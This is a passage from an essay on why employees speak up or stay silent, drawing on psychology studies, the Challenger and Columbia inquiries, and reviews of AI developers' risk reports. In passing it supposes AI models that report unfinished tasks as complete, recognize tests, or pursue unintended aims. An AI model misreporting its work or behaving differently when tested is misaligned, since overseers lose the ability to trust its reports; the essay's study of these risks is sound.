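That possibility fits the work of Sherf and colleagues, who found only a weak relationship between voice and silence. They explain this with two systems of motivation, one that moves people toward things they want and another that moves them away from threats. In their account, people speak up to bring about something better and stay silent to avoid harm to themselves. They count even a warning about harm as an approach toward a goal, because the person giving it accepts a personal risk for the sake of the group.

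A pooled analysis of 162 papers examined how well perceived impact (the belief that speaking up changes things) and psychological safety predict voice and silence. Perceived impact accounted for 67 percent of the variation in voice that the analysis could predict, and psychological safety for 28 percent. For silence, perceived impact accounted for 11 percent of the predictable variation and psychological safety for 85 percent. A good deal of the variation in both remained unpredictable.

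Someone can both speak up more and withhold more than a colleague if she notices more problems. At a single meeting, the engineer either raises a particular problem or doesn't. Over a year, though, she might notice twelve problems, raise eight and keep four to herself, while a less observant colleague might notice three, raise two and keep one to himself.

So people in an outspoken workplace can still withhold particular concerns, which may be the ones that matter most. The internal debate that OpenAI's spokesperson described is evidence of voice, but staff could argue freely about regulation or research methods and still avoid telling a senior colleague that his safety test is badly designed. Managers who want to know what people are withholding would learn more by asking about specific subjects than by counting how many people speak at meetings.

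Silence also seems to matter more than voice for employees' well-being. In Sherf and colleagues' pooled data, silence accounted for 92 percent of the variation in burnout that the two together predicted. A more recent meta-analysis, *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi and colleagues, 2025), also treats voice and silence as separate behaviors. It counts only intentional withholding as silence.

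### How far to trust the surveys

Nearly everything above depends on what people report about themselves. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review of the Measures of Psychological Safety*, reviewed 217 studies and found that all used self-report and none observed behavior. Their literature search dates from October 2021, so it misses newer work. The mismatch that Noort and colleagues found in their plank experiment is a reason to take the reliance on self-report seriously.

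Self-report can create or inflate correlations. An employee who is having a good year may rate her manager, her team and her own candor highly, even if none of them affects the others. Frazier and colleagues found clear signs of this for job performance. Psychological safety correlated 0.40 with subjective ratings of performance but only 0.07 with objective measures such as financial results. The link with performance was also much stronger in published studies (0.54) than in unpublished ones (0.19), which suggests that disappointing results often go unpublished.

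The evidence on voice is somewhat more robust. Frazier and colleagues counted voice among "citizenship behaviors", the helpful things people do beyond their job descriptions. For these behaviors as a group, the correlation with safety did not differ significantly when the same person rated both. It was also about the same in countries where people tolerate uncertainty well (0.34) and in countries where they don't (0.30). The correlation was higher in published studies (0.35) than in unpublished ones (0.26). The true link between safety and voice may therefore be a little weaker than 0.31, but it is probably real.

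Surveys also miss people who have already left. One accountant told Milliken and colleagues that he had left a firm partly because of pressure not to question how things worked. If the most frightened or frustrated employees resign, the average score can rise even though the workplace hasn't improved. A survey of AI company staff is therefore harder to interpret without knowing who left before it took place.

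A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether psychological safety leads people to speak up or the reverse. An engineer might speak up because she feels safe, or she might feel safe because she spoke up last month and nothing bad happened. Edmondson thought both probably happen, and said her 1999 survey could not establish causes.

Following people over time helps separate cause from effect. In Detert and Burris's study of shift managers, leadership explained 2 percent of the variation in later voice when the analysis included earlier voice, but seemed to explain 8 percent when it did not. Most of the apparent effect therefore came from people who had spoken up before continuing to do so. Sherf and colleagues surveyed people every month for six months and found that voice and silence did not predict later feelings of safety or impact, which is evidence against reverse causation. This is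 in some tension with the studies in *Suffering in Silence*, where employees who kept quiet later reported more abuse from their supervisors. Perhaps silence encourages an abusive boss to mistreat people but has little effect on how safe they feel under an ordinary one.

Even monthly surveys cannot rule out a third cause. A new manager might make people feel safer and also start asking directly for their objections, and it would be hard to tell which change led them to speak up. Trials that try to raise psychological safety are better suited to settling this.

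Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023) found that very high levels of psychological safety can hurt performance on routine tasks. Edmondson raised a similar possibility in 1999, writing that asking questions and experimenting take time and may make a team less efficient when its work is repetitive and needs little improvement. Approving a new AI model involves both routine and non-routine work. Running the same standard checks on every model is routine, and a team that feels very safe might do it carelessly. Interpreting a few unexplained runs is not routine, and a team gains more there from members willing to ask awkward questions.

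## How much proof a warning needs: interviews and accident inquiries

An engineer can trust her team completely and still say nothing because she thinks her evidence is too weak. The evidentiary bar is the amount of proof colleagues require before they treat a concern as worth raising or acting on. Edmondson's seven survey statements do not measure it. The best evidence about it comes from interviews about unwritten rules at work and from the inquiries into two space shuttle accidents, where investigators questioned both the people who had decided how much proof to require and those who had been unable to provide it.

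### Unwritten rules about speaking up

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined employees' untested beliefs about speaking up. They began with interviews at a large corporation, where employees were reluctant to voice even suggestions meant to help the company. They then put open-ended questions to a wider group to see whether the same beliefs turned up elsewhere. In two further studies they turned five of the beliefs into questionnaire scales, checked that the scales measured something different from related attitudes, and tested whether they helped to predict silence. They did, according to *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a reader's summary of the paper, which lists the five beliefs. The engineer with the unexplained test runs might hold all of them:

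- The boss identifies with whatever she criticizes. Her manager planned the tests, so he will take doubts about them personally.
- She needs solid data or a solution before she speaks. She has a few odd runs and no explanation.
- She must not go over her boss's head, even if the director is the person who could delay the release.
- She must not embarrass her boss in front of others. If she has not warned him privately, the meeting is the wrong place to object.
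- Speaking up will damage her career.

Only the last belief is clearly about punishment. The others are more about good manners or competent work. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that sometimes "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." An engineer who waits for better data may therefore feel conscientious rather than afraid.

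*Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), a dissertation based on three laboratory and field studies, argues that employees absorb these beliefs from years of dealing with people in authority. If so, the engineer may have learned the rule about data from a professor or an earlier boss. Knoll, Neves and colleagues (2022) examine how an organization's culture may shape the beliefs, which would give her present employer more influence over them. An untested belief can still be correct, since some managers do dismiss anyone who raises a concern without data. A questionnaire about beliefs cannot show whether an engineer has judged her manager correctly.

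The rule about data is also sensible much of the time. An employee who thinks the expense system wastes time can count the hours and suggest a replacement, which makes for a better meeting. But the rule works badly when the harm has not happened yet. Data come mostly from past events, so the most convincing evidence for a new kind of failure is the failure itself. Before it happens, an employee can offer only a possible mechanism, a few odd observations and her judgment. She usually can't offer a solution either, because she does not yet know what is wrong.

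Rare failures make this worse. The engineer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If she has done only 300, she can conclude little from a clean result or from two strange ones. Warnings about AI are often of this kind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned mainly about future failures rather than ones he had observed.

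### Challenger: proving that the motor would fail

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes testimony from these engineers and from the NASA managers who disagreed with them.

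Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, while the coldest O-rings on any previous flight had been 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained on a teleconference that cold rubber would be harder and would seal more slowly, like a brick pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. After the 53-degree flight, he had found jet-black grease between the O-rings of both boosters, a sign that hot gas had got past the first seal. When somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had left soot as well, Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more.

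When asked on the call to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that the launch would be "away from goodness in the current data base." He lacked the numbers partly because nobody had yet produced data on how well cold O-rings spring back into shape, which he and a colleague had been trying to get since October.

Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, did not accept the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager there, said he was appalled by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the problem again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were making no progress. Jerry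 Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues were trying to show that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. He did not notice the change until days later.

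The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that it was impossible to prove the joints would fail in the cold. Five of the six joints of this type on the two boosters held even on the day of the accident, so a prediction that all six would fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could have shown only that failure was more likely than usual, but people were asking him to prove that it would happen.

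The high bar for proof produced some silence, although two engineers argued until they had nothing left to say. About ten engineers took part in Thiokol's private discussion. Boisjoly said that only he and Thompson kept vigorously opposing the launch and that no engineer spoke in favor of it. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody answered. Boisjoly believed that he had already had his say and that managers were entitled to decide.

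The most senior officials who decided on the launch never heard about the argument. Early the next morning, Mulloy and his manager told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been settled. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

Mulloy and Hardy also had arguments on their side. Hardy said that nobody was prevented from speaking and that the questioning was no tougher than at many earlier reviews. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device, not a real joint. He objected to Thiokol inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights. He also objected that a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April.

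Those 24 flights were weaker evidence than they sound. If every launch had a 5 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 29 percent (0.95^24). None of the flights had tested the O-rings in such cold, either.

### Columbia: needing proof to look for proof

Seventeen years later, NASA engineers could not get permission to check whether the shuttle Columbia was damaged. About 82 seconds after it took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA case study (2013). Engineers who saw the launch film wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA staff made three separate requests for images, and there were at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to the inquiry's text published by Spaceflight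 Now. No images were taken, and on February 1 the shuttle broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) found the same reversal as at Thiokol. Managers would not ask for photographs until the engineers proved that the foam had created a safety problem, but the engineers needed the photographs to find out whether it had. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision not to seek images wrong, but he never sent it because he did not want to jump the chain of command. This resembles the rule against going over the boss's head that Detert and Edmondson describe.

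Taking the photographs would have been much less disruptive than cancelling a launch, and they might have mattered. CAIB concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had learned of the damage early enough. The board also found that the information already available during the flight was adequate to determine the foam's effect, so managers could have done more even without the photographs.

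### When an anomaly becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account of the first accident. She thought the decisive events had happened over several years rather than in one evening. Engineers and managers saw damage to the O-rings that the design did not allow for, studied it, decided that the risk was acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made similar damage look more ordinary, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. In her account, managers reached a terrible decision by following NASA's usual procedures, including hard questioning and a preference for numbers over observations. They did not break the agency's rules or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

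Much of the testimony to the Rogers Commission fits her account. After O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, and Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. The officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Even Boisjoly's main chart that night, reused unchanged from an earlier presentation, listed reasons the shuttle could keep flying. He had accepted some damage in familiar conditions and was now trying to persuade people that the cold made this launch different.

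Foam loss has a similar history. The fuel tank was supposed to shed no debris, but after Columbia's first flight in 1981 workers had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said that if they had expected so much debris, they would have had a "difficult time clearing Columbia for flight." Over the next two decades, a "pattern of acceptance" spread through the organization without enough engineering to justify it, and the program's safety staff did not object. Vaughan worked with the Columbia board, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

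NASA needed to protect people who objected if fear was the main problem, but if Vaughan is right, protection would have achieved little, because most people had no objection to voice until the forecast turned cold. They needed a reason to compare the damage with the original design instead of with the previous flight. Neither explanation is complete. Boisjoly thought that management was under heavy pressure to launch, and the Columbia board listed "concerns not voiced" among the failures in both accidents, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. But routine seems to explain why a warning needed so much proof. After years of tolerable damage, another warning about O-rings had to be unusually strong, and the engineers that night had a few photographs and an argument about how cold affects rubber.

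The same thing could happen to the engineer at the AI developer. If the last three models also sometimes reported unfinished tasks as complete, and nothing bad followed, her colleagues may see this as normal. She would then have to show why it matters more in the new model.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that delaying a release costs 1 unit and that the harm it might prevent costs 1,000. If p is the probability that the delay prevents the harm, then delay pays when

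p × 1,000 > 1

so p need only be greater than 0.1 percent. Lund felt he had to be certain that the motor would fail. On these numbers, certainty is a thousand times more than the decision requires.

Here, p is the probability of *preventing* the harm. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that her odd runs reflect a serious fault, and that another week of testing would find such a fault one time in five. Then p is 0.2 percent, the week is worth 2 units, and she should ask for it. A delay that only postpones the same harm by a week is worth very little.

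The calculation also shows why a reasonable warning can be bad for the person who gives it. If p is 0.2 percent, the delay will prevent a disaster once in 500 times. In the other 499 cases, she will have held up her colleagues' work without preventing anything. The company gains on average, but she may get a reputation for false alarms. If her colleagues respect only warnings that prove right at least half the time, they are demanding a probability 500 times higher than the 0.1 percent that justifies a delay in this case.

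The obvious objection is that nobody knows p. The engineer may say 0.2 percent, but she could hardly defend that over 0.02 percent, which would reverse the answer. If the harm is large enough, almost any guess above zero justifies a week's delay, and after that week she can make the same argument for another. A rule that always favors waiting is no use to a company deciding when to release something.

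This objection is right about the guesswork, but the delay need not be endless if it is used for tests that can find the fault. Suppose that each week of testing has an even chance of finding a serious fault if there is one, and that finding it prevents the harm. Each week that finds nothing makes a fault less likely, so another week of testing is worth less. The table shows how much each week is worth for three very different starting guesses about how likely a fault is, assuming each week of delay loses 1 unit of value.

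| Initial guess that there is a serious fault | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Weeks worth waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 10% | 50 | 26 | 14 | 6.8 | 6 |

People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten disagree by only about three weeks over the delay, a real dispute but one a manager can settle. This result depends heavily on how good the tests are. If a week of testing had only a 2 percent chance of finding the fault, the first week would be worth just 0.2 units even to someone who puts the chance of a fault at 1 percent. More waiting would be a poor use of time, although the model would be no safer. The company would have to consider alternatives to delay, such as releasing the model to fewer people, restricting what it can do or not releasing it.

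Delays from weak warnings also add up. If staff raised forty a year, each with a p of 0.2 percent and each justifying a week's delay, the company would lose forty weeks. On paper it should accept this, since it would lose 40 units to avoid an expected loss of 80. In practice managers would probably stop listening long before the fortieth warning, with some reason, because staff who can stop a release with a rough guess will sometimes do so carelessly.

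### Between a hunch and a proof

A workable standard would require different amounts of evidence for different actions, and almost none for raising a concern. An engineer should be able to say what she saw, how it could lead to serious harm and what test might settle the matter, without having run that test. Her company's own rules are especially important here because many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegality.

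The evidence needed to justify an investigation should depend on how much time, money and disruption the investigation involves. Photographing Columbia's wing would have been a small effort compared with the loss of seven lives and a shuttle, so a plausible worry should have been enough to justify it. Stopping a release is more disruptive and can reasonably require more evidence. Even then, whoever asks for a delay can name the test, the date it will end and the result that would change the decision. Doing so answers the complaint about endless delay better than arguing over probabilities would.

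Thiokol's engineers proposed another kind of standard, staying within conditions already tested, which requires no estimate of p. The launch was going to be far colder than any before it, so under this rule it would have been stopped unless someone showed that the cold was harmless.

Mulloy had a point when he complained about getting a new rule on the eve of a launch, and the remedy is to agree on the limits in advance. But if people can meet a written limit without making anything safer, it only gives them a way to end the argument. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, thought the boosters were qualified only down to 40°F, so he could not see how NASA could accept a launch at 26°F. Mulloy told him that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine" because so much fuel would barely cool in a few hours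 even at 100 below zero.

Staying within tested conditions is harder for AI developers, because a new frontier model is supposed to do things that earlier models couldn't. A rule against going beyond past experience would stop every release. The rule would have to cover something narrower, such as an unexplained false report by a model that the company is about to trust with important work.

### Who has to prove what at an AI developer

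At least in its published reports, Anthropic accepts the burden of proving safety. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models acting on their own against human wishes was very low, though "not fully negligible." Anthropic now publishes such arguments regularly. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers models up to mid-July and bases its case on numbered claims, including that an unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very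 low" to "low".

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assessed that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

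The two judgments are consistent, but the decision they support depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove danger, METR did not do so, and Anthropic can proceed. If Anthropic must prove safety, METR's reviewers thought it had not done that either, and the company should hold back or find better evidence. The reviewers were not asked to decide which rule applies. Their reason for agreeing, that the model's abilities are limited, also becomes less reassuring with each more capable model.

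Even if a company is right that a risk is low, it can be wrong to accept it. If a catastrophe would do 100,000 times as much harm as a delay, delaying is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.001 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. Many people would call a risk of 0.1 percent low, but it is a hundred times that threshold.

METR had earlier reached a similar split verdict on Anthropic's February report about whether its models could take over research and development. METR (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It was persuaded partly by later evidence, including its own tests. It also criticized a small staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The slip was minor, but it is the same mistake as taking silence on a conference call for agreement.

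METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An early warning threshold is an intermediate standard, since it is supposed to prompt action before anyone can prove danger. It works only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, and they could not tell from Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, which had become too easy. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since the previous report.

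Outsiders will have trouble resolving such disputes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the October review of misalignment, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers said they did not change their conclusions. Still, Anthropic held the veto, whereas at NASA, Hardy would not launch without the contractor's agreement. METR could say that the case for safety was inadequate, but it had no power to stop anything.

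Anthropic had once gone further, according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. By Calvin's account, the company had committed to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, but dropped that commitment in a policy change. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. His defense has some merit, because it is unclear whether any company could meet a strict burden of proof today. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught them to do well on the tests. If no company can prove its systems safe, requiring proof amounts to requiring a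 halt. Some people want a halt, but they should argue for it openly rather than through a standard of evidence nobody can meet.

Without the commitment, though, an inadequate case for safety has no automatic consequence, and someone inside the company has to argue that it should have one. That is hard if she must also prove that the model is dangerous. METR's reviews suggest a more manageable task. The engineer could tell the meeting that the evidence for release does not explain her odd runs, and ask for an explanation before anyone relies on that evidence. She can support that claim with what she already has, and colleagues who disagree will have to explain the runs.

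## Whether mission and loyalty encourage or suppress dissent: experiments and field studies

The engineer can now support the claim that the evidence for release does not explain her odd runs. The strength of her belief in the company's mission may affect whether she makes that claim, but psychologists disagree about whether strong belief would make her more or less likely to speak up.

### Two opposite predictions

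Some researchers expect people who believe in a mission to go along with harmful decisions. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, base this view partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers thought they were giving increasingly strong electric shocks to a man who kept making mistakes in a memory test. In the best-known version, 65 percent continued to 450 volts. Haslam and Reicher conclude that the volunteers were willing to hurt a stranger because they believed in the science, although the result is usually taken as evidence of blind obedience. One volunteer said afterwards that he was happy to have been of service. Volunteers tended to continue when the experimenter told them that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said they had no other choice. They also complied less in a commercial building than at Yale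 University.

If this is right, staff who believe in a mission might accept a risk for humanity's sake that they would refuse to take for profit.

Others expect believers to object, because they care most about what the group does. Hirschman's concept of loyalty fits this view, since people who are slow to leave have more reason to complain. Haslam and Reicher saw commitment support both resistance and oppression in a mock prison, where they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners and then left them to organize themselves. Prisoners who came to see themselves as a group successfully challenged the guards and created a more equal system. Later, a highly committed group of participants conspired to replace that system with a much harsher hierarchy.

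### Fairness against loyalty

In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) proposed that whistleblowers have to choose between fairness, which means treating everyone by the same standard, and loyalty, by which they mean favoring one's own group. They ran five studies with paid online participants.

In the first study, 83 people answered questions about their values, such as whether they would rather be friends with someone who is fair to everybody or someone devoted to family and friends. They then rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. People who preferred fairness rated themselves more likely to report, though the correlation was modest (0.28).

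Two experiments then tested whether preferring justice to loyalty makes people more willing to report wrongdoing. In the first, 142 people wrote a short essay on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse. On a seven-point scale of willingness to report, those who argued for justice averaged 4.98 and those who argued for loyalty averaged 4.47. The essays made almost no difference when the culprit was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37) but a large difference when the culprit was a close relative (4.44 against 3.56). The researchers repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essay and the questions as separate studies so that participants would be less likely to guess the purpose. The averages were 4.67 for justice and 4.30 for loyalty.

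Another experiment came closer to measuring real behavior. In it, 157 people wrote about either fairness or loyalty among online workers, then saw a careless piece of typing that another worker had supposedly submitted. Those who had written about fairness were more willing to say that he had broken the rules and that the researchers should block him from future studies (4.36 against 3.72). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person from the fairness group would score higher than one from the loyalty group about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Reporting an anonymous stranger for bad typing is also much easier than reporting a colleague.

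In the remaining study, 135 people recalled a time when they had reported someone they knew or had decided not to. They mainly cited fairness as their reason for reporting and loyalty as their reason for keeping quiet. This evidence is weaker because people who kept quiet out of fear may cite loyalty instead, as it is more flattering.

None of the three experiments included a neutral essay, so they cannot show whether praising fairness made people more willing to report or praising loyalty made them less willing. The samples were small, and two of the three main results would turn up by chance two or three times in a hundred if the essays had no effect. Other laboratories have often failed to replicate social psychology findings of this kind. The paper also prints the same test statistic for both essay experiments, apparently a copying error, since the other figures for the repeat experiment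 are consistent with one another. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz, Dungan and Young cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets, but suggested that employers who want people to report wrongdoing could emphasize fairness in their mission statements.

In contrast, Hildreth et al. (2016) found that reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behavior. But Francesca Gino co-authored the paper, and journals have retracted other papers of hers, so this finding needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

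Differences in whom people feel loyal to may explain the disagreement. Waytz and colleagues suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers also choose between loyalty to a narrow group and loyalty to a more inclusive one that contains it. The engineer could be loyal to the friend who designed the tests, to her company or to humanity. AI developers' missions refer to humanity, the most inclusive of these groups. That should encourage her to speak if she is thinking about humanity, rather than the nine people at the table, when her manager asks for objections.

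### What federal employees did

The best evidence from real workplaces comes from a 2010 survey of US federal employees, which Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) analyzed in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*. Of the employees who received the survey, 58 percent (42,020) answered it, and 3,770 of those said they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. The researchers compared 1,764 who had told somebody able to act on it with 1,312 who had not reported it, leaving out people who had told only friends, family or coworkers. Of the people compared, 57 percent had reported what they saw.

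The table shows how the odds of reporting changed with a one-point rise in each attitude, measured on a four- or five-point scale. The last column gives the corresponding share of people who would report, starting from 57 percent.

| Attitude | Change in odds of reporting | Share who would report |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +32% | 64% |
| Understanding of the bodies that handle reports | +16% | 61% |
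| Belief that the organization is fair | +13% | 60% |
| Fear of reprisal | None | 57% |
| Loyalty | −12% | 54% |
| Importance placed on anonymity and protection | −15% | 53% |
| Doubts about proof or seriousness | −17% | 53% |

Concern for others had the strongest link with reporting, though it was only moderate. Doubts about the evidence mattered at least as much as loyalty, as one would expect if the need for strong evidence keeps people quiet. The link with loyalty was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance after the researchers accounted for how frequent and expensive the wrongdoing was.

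The names of these attitudes are a little misleading. The "concern for others" items covered whether employees found public service meaningful and would make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency." That is close to what people at an AI developer mean by believing in the mission. The "loyalty" items covered whether employees worried about getting someone in trouble, harming the agency's reputation, upsetting coworkers or seeming disloyal. An engineer could be devoted to her company's purpose and have few of these worries. So in this survey, commitment to the mission was associated with speaking up, while employees who worried about colleagues and reputation tended to stay silent.

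However, employees answered after the fact, and someone who had reported wrongdoing might describe herself as more public-spirited because of it. Dungan and colleagues tried to address this by asking 150 American workers about their attitudes before mentioning whistleblowing. Again, workers who were more concerned for others were more willing to report, those who were more loyal were less willing, and nothing else had a clear effect. But these workers only said what they would do. The federal cases also differ from the engineer's, since most involved waste and only 4 percent involved a danger to public health or safety.

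Of the 1,764 federal whistleblowers, 87, or about 5 percent, bypassed their own agencies and reported only to an outside body such as a law enforcement agency, a union or the press. Another 272 reported both internally and externally. Employees who considered their organization fair were more likely to keep their reports inside it. Loyalty and concern for others had no clear effect on this choice, so managers have little reason, based on this survey, to assume that someone who goes outside cares less about the agency's work.

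Close-knit groups can encourage or discourage reporting, depending on who did wrong. Researchers combined data on federal employees in 24 departments and agencies with an experiment using invented cases. They found that people in cohesive groups were less likely to report one of their own members. They were more likely to report an outsider, since they could count on their colleagues' support. The engineer's problem concerns a model her own colleagues built, and they may also take her objection personally. According to Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015), people who took part in morally questionable behavior often disparage those who speak out against it.

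### What people predict and what they do

People's predictions can be a poor guide to their behavior. Federal employees who feared reprisal said they would be less likely to report wrongdoing, but fear of reprisal was unrelated to whether employees had actually reported it.

A 2012 experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange showed a much wider gap between what people predict they would do and what people do. A researcher asked 149 Dutch students to write an enthusiastic message recruiting fellow students for a risky study of sensory deprivation, and told them he would hide the risks from the recruits. The students could refuse, or they could report him to an ethics committee by mailing a form. Of the students, 77 percent wrote the message, 14 percent refused and 9 percent reported him. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4 percent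 thought they would comply. Personality measures did not distinguish those who reported him from the others.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, followed this up with 600 students in Italy. They dropped the ethics form and varied the situation, with 100 students in each version. The researcher told participants that his earlier subjects had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations, that he had refused to let some of them leave, and that his career mattered more to him than their safety.

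| Situation | Refused to write the message |
|---|---|
| Students reading a description and predicting what they would do | 86% |
| Alone with the researcher's request | 21% |
| Told that the previous student had refused | 26% |
| Had just refused a different unethical request | 42% |
| Would also have to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Sitting with two students who objected aloud | 76% |

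Seeing two people in the room object had a large effect, while hearing that an absent student had refused made no clear difference. By analogy, a colleague who speaks first at the release meeting may help the engineer more than news that someone at another lab has objected, although the experiment tested two objectors, not one. The prospect of tedious meetings also led many more students to refuse, so some who rightly refused did so for selfish reasons. One student admitted thinking the research was valuable but not wanting to attend the meetings.

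Bocchiaro and Zimbardo noted that asking "What would you do?" may itself hint that something is wrong, which would exaggerate the gap. Some students may also have thought they were doing the researcher a favor. Still, the gap is so large that a survey in which most staff say they would object to a dangerous release should not reassure an AI developer.

### Dissent from committed members

The students had no particular attachment to the researcher or his work. The psychologist Dominic Packer developed the normative conflict model to explain how attachment affects dissent. A norm is what a group normally does or accepts, such as releasing a model once it passes the standard tests. According to *Loyal rebels?* (2017), which applies the model to workplaces, members who identify strongly with a group follow its norms unless they see a better standard, in which case they object in order to improve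 the group. Members who identify weakly with the group and dislike a norm are more likely to distance themselves from the group than to try to change it.

So dissent requires both the ability to form a different view and the motivation to express it. According to groupthink theory, attachment to the group interferes with both. In the normative conflict model, attachment motivates members to speak up, but only if they think doing so will help the group.

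Experiments on the model mostly support this. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. Strongly identified people who recalled past disagreements also said they had spoken for the good of the group. In *To dissent and protect*, strongly identified Republicans who disagreed with their party's usual opinion were more willing to dissent than weakly identified ones, but only if that opinion made them fear for the party's future. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* reports two experiments that varied how abstractly people thought, because abstract thought favors long-term goals. When people thought abstractly, strongly identified members were more willing to dissent than weakly identified ones.

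These experiments mostly measured what people said they were willing to do, and the Italian students' predictions are a reason not to take such answers at face value. Workplace findings are also mixed. Some studies have found that employees who identify strongly with their employer are more likely to break rules for its benefit, while others have found the opposite or no link. The model can explain these results, since attachment should lead to dissent only where employees see something wrong, but this explanation still needs direct tests.

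The model predicts dissent when members think a norm harms *the group*, but the engineer is worried about the public. At an ordinary company, a product could hurt outsiders without hurting the firm, and loyal staff might feel no conflict. If a company exists to protect the public, hurting the public means failing at its purpose, which gives loyal staff a reason to object, but only if they recognize the harm. An engineer who accepts the race rationale, the argument that slowing down would let a less careful developer take the lead, could believe that a risky release serves the mission, and she would then feel no conflict.

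### Zookeepers and the price of a calling

Zookeeping shows commitment to a purpose more clearly than most jobs. According to Longreads, the work is dirty, repetitive and badly paid, yet people volunteer for years and move across the country to get it. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers, many of whom described their work as a calling, something they were meant to do and had a duty to do well. The researchers then tested ideas from the interviews in a survey of keepers at 157 zoos.

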